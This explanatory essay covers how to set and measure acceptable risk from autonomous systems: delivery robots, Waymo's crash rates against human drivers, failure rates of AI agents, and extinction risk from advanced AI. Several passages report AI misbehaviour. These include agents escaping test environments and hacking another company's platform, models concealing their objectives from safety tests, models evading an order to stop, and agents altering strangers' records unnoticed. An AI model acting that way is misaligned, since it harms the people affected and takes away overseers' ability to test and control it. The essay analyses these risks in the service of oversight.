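Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages. Developers would first test what a robot can do and make its appearance match its abilities, and a group of experts would decide where it is suitable. The robot would then work in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, where people could rule out behaviour that helps some and harms others. It could enter private homes only after that. This approach protects people outside an organisation less well, because a museum can identify its staff and visitors and ask them what they think, but nobody can list in advance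 the people who will pass a robot on a pavement.

The three conditions also don't specify an acceptable failure rate. Two people could accept all of them and still disagree about whether nine deaths a year are too many. The conditions are more useful for ruling out bad arguments, such as the claim that a risk must be acceptable because the company has taken every available precaution. Van Lier and colleagues wrote them for robots and leave open how they would apply to systems built on language models.

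### Why one rate is not enough

Each resident's risk of being killed by the robots is one in a million a year, which meets HSE's guideline for a broadly acceptable risk, but the robots still kill ten people a year. In a town of 10,000, the same individual risk would mean about one death a century. HSE recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society won't accept.

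Risks from different products add up too. A hundred services that each just met the guideline would together reach HSE's upper limit for the public.

Scale matters even more for software agents. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 10 million tasks, and people give it 1 billion tasks a day:

1/10,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 100 harmful acts a day

That comes to about 36,500 harmful acts a year. At the same rate, a human assistant who completed 50 tasks a day, 250 days a year, would commit one harmful act every 800 years. A regulator would have good reason to worry about the agent even at a failure rate that would give an employer no reason to worry about the assistant.

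When use of an agent grows tenfold, a website owner who never uses agents may receive ten times as many visits from it. To keep that owner's risk constant, the developer has to cut the failure rate to a tenth. The developer could reply that the benefits grow along with the harms, so if each task is worth doing at the current failure rate, a billion tasks should be too, and the limit shouldn't become stricter. This is a good reply when the people at risk also get the benefits, but it doesn't justify the added risk to an owner who never uses agents.

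The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. If each visit is one task and the site bears the harm, a website that receives a million agent visits a day could expect a harmful act every ten days, while a site with ten visits a day could expect one about every 2,700 years. And harmful acts vary too much in severity for a single rate to be useful. A hundred misdirected emails a day might be tolerable if people can easily ignore them, but a hundred deleted medical records would not be.

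Failures that happen together need their own limit. For major industrial sites, HSE proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. A robot fleet with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a faulty update that kills 10,000 residents would meet the one-in-a-million guideline for each person. But that chance is five times the limit for multiple deaths, which applies to accidents that kill as few as 50.

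### The limit each moral test would set

The moral tests differ about what to limit as well as how strictly to limit it. Some apply to one person's risk, others to total harm or to the chance that anyone dies. The table applies them to the current robots, without assuming that they replace vans:

| Test | How it sets the limit | Verdict on the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | Reduce the risk until the next precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents | Allowed |
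| Rights, with a threshold | Cap each person's risk | Depends on the cap, for which nobody has found a principled figure |
| Fair system of risks | Allow a risk only if the system benefits each person exposed and is equitable | Not allowed unless non-users also gain |
| Ex ante contractualism | Compare one person's risk with the cost to one person of reducing it | Allowed while the risk is evenly spread |
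| Ex post contractualism | Keep the risk so low that no death is foreseeable, which here means well below 1 in 9 million for each non-user | Not allowed for the sake of convenience |
| Consent | Allow whatever risk each person accepts | Not allowed without their agreement |
| Compensation | Allow injuries that payment can fully make up for | Helps to justify injuries but not deaths |

HSE combines several of these ideas because each has problems on its own. A cap on individual risk is based on the idea that everyone has a right to some protection, but regulators who rely only on caps may plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that, but sets no upper limit on the danger to one person. Regulators could instead require the best available technology, but that might force a furniture factory to be as clean as one that makes medicines. HSE therefore caps the risk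 first and weighs costs against benefits below the cap, with a bias towards safety.

The robot city could license the service in a similar way and add a limit on total deaths. There is no formula for that limit, so elected officials would have to choose it and defend it to the people at risk. If they chose five deaths a year, the company would have to adopt the slower design immediately. If deliveries later doubled and deaths rose in proportion, the company would have to halve the risk of each delivery again.

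## Testing whether a failure rate is met

If the city limited the robots to five deaths a year, someone would have to check whether the company was meeting that limit. One year's count wouldn't be enough to tell, because a fleet that averaged exactly five deaths a year would exceed five in about 38% of years by chance.

The best-documented attempt to measure a failure rate of this kind concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

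### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. Its crash counts come from reports that NHTSA has required operators of automated vehicles to file since 2021. NHTSA doesn't require operators to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its own.

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the researchers then adjust for location, using a method developed at the company and described in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). If Waymo does a tenth of its driving in one small area, the human crash rate there gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark.

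The last step corrects for injury crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the police-reported count by about 47% (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). It makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag.

Human and robotaxi crash rates must also be measured in the same unit. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if it were compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

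### The record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash in which someone touched or hit its vehicle, whoever was at fault. The counts in the first and last rows below follow from the percentages it publishes, and the ranges assume that the human benchmark is exact:

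| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The ranges account for chance variation in small counts. The *Poisson distribution* describes this variation when rare events happen independently at a steady average rate. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 14.4 pedestrian crashes, the chance of seven or fewer would be only 2.5%, and if it were 2.8, the chance of seven or more would also be 2.5%. The 95% range for the true average is therefore about 2.8 to 14.4. Dividing both ends by 93 gives 3% and 15.5% of the human figure, or a reduction of roughly 84% to 97%.

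The benchmark isn't exact, but it would have to be more than six times too high before the range included no improvement. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the estimate for human drivers would be about 63 pedestrian crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer.

### Occupants and everyone else

Airbag deployments give a rough way to compare the danger to people inside Waymo's cars with the danger to people in other vehicles. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo vehicle were 95% below the figure for human drivers, but crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle involved were only 82% below it.

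The second figure includes the first, so the difference is larger than it looks. In the four cities for which Waymo gives both figures, human drivers would have had about 126 crashes that set off an airbag only in another vehicle, and Waymo had about 65. That is about half as many, whereas Waymo had 95% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in its own vehicles.

This doesn't show that Waymo's cars protect their passengers by putting other people at greater risk, because most of the remaining difference could come from human drivers running into the cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. Better software can prevent the first kind of crash much more easily than the second.

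Airbag deployments also don't measure harm to people on foot, whose safety seems to have improved about as much as the passengers'. All these figures count crashes rather than injured people, because NHTSA's reports give only the worst injury in each crash. A crash that injures four pedestrians therefore counts the same as a crash that injures one.

### Why deaths take so long to count

A fleet with a true rate of r deaths per mile has a chance of e^(−rm) of causing none in m miles. That chance drops to 5% when r × m is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

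miles needed with no deaths = 3 ÷ rate to rule out

American roads had 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. A fleet would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than that. If one person died, it would need about 395 million.

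Even a much safer fleet could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the national one, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. It would need to drive about 1.7 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. These figures are rough for a robotaxi company, since the national rate includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed instead of vehicles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries.

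The delivery robots have the same problem, although they kill more people. Suppose they kill ten residents in their first year. The 95% range for their true average would be 4.8 to 18.4 deaths a year. The cost–benefit analyst would switch to the slower design if the average were above 15.4, so one year of data wouldn't show which design to choose. After three years and 30 deaths, the range would be 6.7 to 14.3, and the analyst could keep the current design with some confidence.

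### Who checks the numbers

Waymo's employees chose the methods and did the analysis, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt the results. The company says that it uses public crash reports and publishes the data needed to repeat its calculations. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier version of the analysis covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in an academic journal. Waymo (2025) also lists mistakes in its release notes, such as a download that wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injuries.

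The best independent check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), who read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The injury result is close to Waymo's own. But Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

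IIHS still had to get the mileage figures from Waymo. It couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand won't be possible as fleets grow.

A language model can process the reports faster, but it may repeat the company's version of events. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used one to classify crashes from several operators. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. Working from the operators' written descriptions, the model classified only seven of them that way.

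Waymo is also less careful in its publicity than on its data page, which warns that no perfect comparison exists. Waymo (2026) calls the same data "unequivocal" and says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries. That number is the estimated reduction in injury crashes, and it would be about 513 without the correction for unreported crashes.

### Empty cars and average drivers

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so some of their crashes injure fewer people however well they drive. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes Jang compared, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of the driverless ones. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference.

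Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that its airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. This is a good reply where non-users are concerned, because an empty car hurts a pedestrian just as badly as a full one. But empty trips endanger pedestrians while nobody is getting a ride. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its rate of pedestrian injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be twice its rate over all miles, and would still be 85% below the human rate.

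Another criticism is that an average including drunk and distracted drivers is easy to beat. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If careful drivers had 40% of the average crash rate, as in the earlier invented figures, they would have had about 37 pedestrian crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's seven would be 81% fewer.

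Taxi and ride-hailing drivers might be a closer match. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared self-driving cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo. Waymo says public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers is still too limited to cover a wide range of crashes. Waymo's main comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more at night. Its researchers have since built benchmarks that make this adjustment in *Do time of day and day of week matter...*.

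### Failures that the crash counts miss

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little to draw conclusions. In June 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Even a perfect crash record on city streets would not have revealed this fault. Waymo had updated the software on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*.

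Other failures on city streets cause no crash. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo said it had finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...*). Waymo had reported no collisions, so the injury figures include none of these incidents, even though a child crossing in front of the bus would have been in danger.

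The crash counts can also make Waymo's driving look worse than it is. In July 2026, a crash in Los Angeles left a woman critically injured. Waymo said that another car had hit a pedestrian and then swerved into its vehicle (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). That month in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo (The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash...*). In August, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

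All three crashes happened after the June cut-off, and Dallas and Miami Beach are outside the five cities. With only three serious crashes in the record, a few more like these would noticeably change the result. Waymo is still right to count them, because a company that could leave out crashes it blamed on others would have too much control over its own score.

### Why AI agents are harder to test

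Developers of AI agents publish nothing comparable to Waymo's mileage. OpenAI has published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. That would be one case in about 530,000 tasks if the agents had done 10 million tasks, or one in about 530 million if they had done 10 billion. Without the number of tasks, nobody outside the company can tell whether an agent misbehaves often or misbehaves rarely but is used heavily.

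The count of harms is unreliable too. A car crash usually leaves damage and witnesses, and a robotaxi's sensors record it, but an agent can alter a stranger's records without anyone noticing. In the Australian and Philadelphia cases, the people affected found out only months later. A low count may therefore mean either that the agent is safe or that nobody has checked for harm.

Agents have a statistical advantage over cars because they build up experience very quickly. To show that an agent does something harmful less than once in 10 million tasks, a developer would need 30 million tasks without a harmful act. At a billion tasks a day, that takes about 43 minutes. But someone would have to examine all 30 million closely enough to notice harm to people who weren't using the agent.

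A developer could estimate how many cases it was missing by comparing two lists. Suppose its own monitoring finds 40 harmful acts, outsiders report 30, and six appear on both lists. The monitoring has then caught six of the outsiders' 30 cases, or a fifth. If it also caught a fifth of all cases, the total is about

40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

The two lists together contain 64 different cases, so about 136 remain undiscovered if the two methods find cases independently. If both tend to find the most obvious cases, more than that remain.

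### What a usable report would contain

Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, describe what outsiders need in order to judge self-driving cars. Much of it carries over to agents:

| | Robotaxis | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Miles, by location and road type | Tasks, by type and by what the agent could access |
| Harm | Crashes by severity, including injuries outside the car | Harmful acts by severity, including harm to non-users |
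| Near misses | Closed ramps entered, school buses passed | Restrictions bypassed, harmful actions blocked in time |
| Detection | Sensor records and police reports | Share of tasks checked, and days from each act to its discovery |
| Comparison | Human drivers in the same places | Earlier models, or people doing the same work |

The developer should publish its definitions and its benchmark before it has the results. Otherwise it can try many comparisons and report only the favorable ones. If an agent were no safer than its predecessor, and each comparison had a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement, a developer that made 20 independent comparisons would have a 64% chance of finding at least one improvement to report.

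The report should also separate results by software version. Waymo combines all its versions because dividing the miles would make each result less certain. That is reasonable for measuring the overall effect, but it makes a new fault hard to detect. Even with no pedestrian injuries, a new version would need about 9 million miles to show that it was safer than human drivers, and about 116 million to show that it was no worse than Waymo's past record.

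Outside researchers need enough access to check the counts. For robotaxis, a list of crashes and a map of miles driven may suffice. Agents' records contain users' private messages, so auditors might have to work inside the developer's systems or examine a sample with the names removed. They would also need to see any reports from people without accounts.

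## Catastrophic risk imposed on everyone

Several AI developers have warned that their own technology could cause human extinction. Developers can estimate the rate of frequent failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, by counting them, but nobody can estimate the chance of extinction this way because no one would survive to record the first case.

Nobody can avoid a danger to the whole planet the way a resident can avoid a street full of robots. Such a catastrophe would kill users and non-users alike, including the developers' own families. The risk is still nonreciprocal in Fletcher's sense, because a farmer who has never used AI poses no comparable risk to the developers. The developers also chose the risk and can profit from it.

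### How large is the risk?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That phrase could cover disasters that most people survive, and the estimate has no date. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. One Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

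Other forecasters are less worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

Saeri and colleagues also surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. Even with practical safeguards, the estimates for five kinds of risk stayed above 10%.

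A catastrophe in the survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so these figures aren't chances of extinction. At $13 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 8,000 deaths, which makes the financial threshold much lower than the one for deaths. The kinds of risk also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added up. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as expert belief, not measured frequencies.

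A 1% chance that everyone dies within ten years gives each person an average risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times Britain's upper limit on risk to the public. The tournament's 3%, spread over 75 years, is about 1 in 2,500 a year, or four times the limit. To stay within the limit, developers would have to keep the chance of extinction below about 0.1% per decade, and nobody knows how to test whether a system meets that standard.

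The people making these estimates may also be biased in either direction. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone is more likely to study AI risk and answer surveys about it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", which means exaggerating the danger to make its products seem powerful. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays the danger down to investors, as he writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

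A decision-maker who can't tell which experts are right still can't ignore the pessimists. Suppose one group puts the risk of catastrophe over a decade at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. The combined estimate falls below 1% only if the decision-maker gives the pessimists less than about a 4.5% chance of being right.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. According to Nolan, the company warned in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and possibly for the whole insurance industry, to cover. Anthropic's current policy may not provide enough cover either, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

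Insurance premiums also give developers little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident kills a thousand people or a billion.

Weil has suggested making developers pay for such risks earlier, through extra damages when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose an accident showed that a company had taken a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a million people. At $13 million per death, the expected harm would be $1.3 billion, and a court could add that sum to the victims' award. The company would pay while it still had money and courts still functioned, but this works only if a smaller accident comes first.

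Anthropic's IPO filing contains 69,800 words warning investors about risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that few of those words concern the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus. That would help non-users understand the danger, but unlike investors, they still couldn't choose to stay out.

### Speed or delay

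Someone who compares total benefits also has to count the people AI might save. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would bring medicine that extends this to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

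(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The result therefore depends heavily on a guess about future medicine.

Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would die in the meantime. Bostrom's model gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, and assumes that safety research removes a constant share of the remaining AI risk each year. Rearranging his formula shows when to stop waiting:

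risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed of safety progress. If the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 25% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is 2.8 years, which lowers the risk to 19%. If the risk halves each year, the best wait is 2.9 years, which lowers it to 3.4%.

However, the 2.5% death rate is too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to only about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people each year. If the formula uses that rate and the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait grows to more than ten years. Bostrom's figure correctly gives an average of 40 more years of life, but most people alive today will die decades from now, and a short delay doesn't affect those deaths.

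Bostrom also tries more complicated models, in which the best delay is longer if people are cautious about gambling with their lives and shorter if they can expect a much better life afterwards. People who are old, sick or poor generally gain the most from moving quickly. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he often favours building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release.

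Bostrom leaves the question of future people to later work, but counting them can reverse the conclusion. Delaying AI by a year would lose at most 62 million lives, the number of people who die each year. That delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.76 percentage points when only people alive today count, or by 0.006 points when a trillion possible future people count too.

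Waiting forever to deploy AGI would be a mistake, because something else might wipe out humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, which is worrying if such people make the decision.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show who survives. Bostrom notes his risk figure could represent the share of humanity that a launch kills. In the simple model, killing 96% of people would still raise the average if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A critic discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of speed anyway.

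The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused. Bostrom's analysis implies that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, nevertheless calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Complaints about a shared death

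An ex ante contractualist can object to a large risk without adding up losses across people. If each one-in-a-million chance of death is valued at $13, a 1% risk of death is a $130,000 burden on each person. Few people would lose that much by waiting a few years for a better coding assistant.

The verdict can change if AI would save lives. Suppose a patient will die this year unless superintelligence finds a cure, and waiting another year would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The patient's complaint against waiting is almost certain death, while everyone else's complaint against launching is an extra 1% risk. An ex ante contractualist would have to launch now, even if the launch could save only this patient and waiting would prevent 82 million deaths on average. Frick's trapped miner case raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

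Judging ex post may not help, because extinction raises the same problem as the rare faulty update in the robot city. If an ex post contractualist discounts each death by the chance that it happens, a 1% risk of extinction gives each person a complaint only a hundredth as strong as a complaint against certain death. The nine deaths expected from the delivery robots would then produce a stronger complaint than a 1% chance of 8.2 billion deaths.

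Endörfer's rule about foreseeable harm gives conflicting results here. The expected number of victims is 82 million, far above one, so by that measure the deaths should count in full. But there is only a 1% chance that there will be any victims, so the deaths don't seem foreseeable. A contractualist who wants to condemn extinction risk should use the expected number of victims, but then has to explain why a harm that probably won't happen counts in full.

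The philosopher Emma Curran argues that both approaches give people very weak claims to protection from catastrophes. Suppose we can either save one person who is about to die, or fund research that lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by 0.00005 percentage points. The research saves 50 lives on average, but lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 2 million. Anyone who refuses to add up small claims has to save the one person.

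Developers can't rely on this argument to dismiss the danger as a whole, because a 1% risk of death is 20,000 times larger than 1 in 2 million. They also create the danger, whereas people who decline to fund the research only fail to reduce it. The argument is more useful to a developer defending a single training run that adds very little risk. But a thousand such runs could create a serious danger even if no single run gave anyone a strong complaint, which is a good reason to judge them together.

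### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five groups of companies from building more powerful AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

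The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. They allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

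The nonprofits want a court order that would stop the companies from developing or releasing more capable systems. It would also stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Such an order suits a harm that money can't repair. The day after the suit began, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had filed a response.

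Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers had already expressed doubts about suing before a disaster happens. One difficulty is showing that anyone has a right to sue yet. Under this California law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say the companies' systems have forced them to divert resources from planned work, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). In a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna, California's supreme court accepted in 2023 that this kind of loss can be enough, but the AI companies may dispute it here.

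The plaintiffs must also persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough to justify stopping the companies. They quote executives' warnings, including Amodei's 25% estimate, but the companies can reply that these are opinions. The plaintiffs have firmer evidence of smaller harms. They say, for example, that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. A judge who accepted that evidence could still order better containment rather than halt development.

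### The developers' case

Developers reply that stopping would also lead to deaths. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They add that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power. Non-users share some of these benefits, so a ban could harm them too. But the order the nonprofits want targets more capable systems, so people could keep the benefits of existing ones.

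Developers also point to their safeguards. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and has a policy on when to slow development or strengthen protections. The company was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments.

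Anthropic told investors in a filing that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also said that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. Slowing down when tests reveal danger gives little protection if the model can hide the danger from the tests.

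### Does it matter that others would do it?

Companies also argue that stopping would achieve nothing because their rivals would carry on. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will lose to competitors if it doesn't automate its own research, and is unwilling to slow the most advanced AI development on its own.

This argument has some force if a company makes the race safer. Suppose its rivals would create a 10% risk of catastrophe without it. Everyone is better off if the company's safety research spreads and cuts the risk to 8%, but worse off if the company makes its rivals hurry and the risk rises to 12%. The company therefore needs evidence of its effect on its rivals, and its profits give it a strong reason to judge that effect favourably. The survey's experts considered competition itself one of the most severe AI risks.

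A company may still be wrong to take part even if its withdrawal would change nothing. Suppose five factories each release enough poison to kill everyone in a town downstream. Each owner can truthfully say that the townspeople would die anyway. If that justified releasing the poison, the owners could kill the whole town without any of them doing wrong.

Contractualists can avoid this result by judging general principles. A principle that lets people impose a deadly risk whenever others would do the same allows all five factories to continue. A principle that requires each owner to stop if the others will stop protects the town, and no owner loses business to the rest. The plaintiffs in California similarly object that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable".

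Having rivals can at most excuse a company for not stopping alone while it makes a serious effort to get everyone to stop together. In June 2026, according to Bloomberg, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers in every country agreed to it and someone could enforce it. A company that believes this should support binding rules, accept outside inspection and say in advance when it would stop, because otherwise every company can claim to be waiting for the rest.

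Bostrom warns that a joint pause could shift work to less careful developers or secret military programmes, and that enforcing a worldwide ban might require dangerous concentrations of power. He sees fewer problems when the leading company uses its own lead to take extra precautions. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months, which might be too short to fix a serious fault.

### Limits on capability

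In their November statement, Altman and Brockman also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could change over time, but companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

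Their suggested measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability. But a limit on perplexity could miss much of what makes a model capable, because further training can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

Two models could predict text equally well even if only one could design a dangerous virus or evade an order to stop. A useful limit would therefore need direct tests for such abilities and a cap on the remaining probability of catastrophe. If the companies chose that cap and decided among themselves whether they had met it, they would still be setting the risk for everyone else. Governments could set it with more authority, but one country's government can't consent for the rest of the world, so a limit on extinction risk would need international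 agreement.
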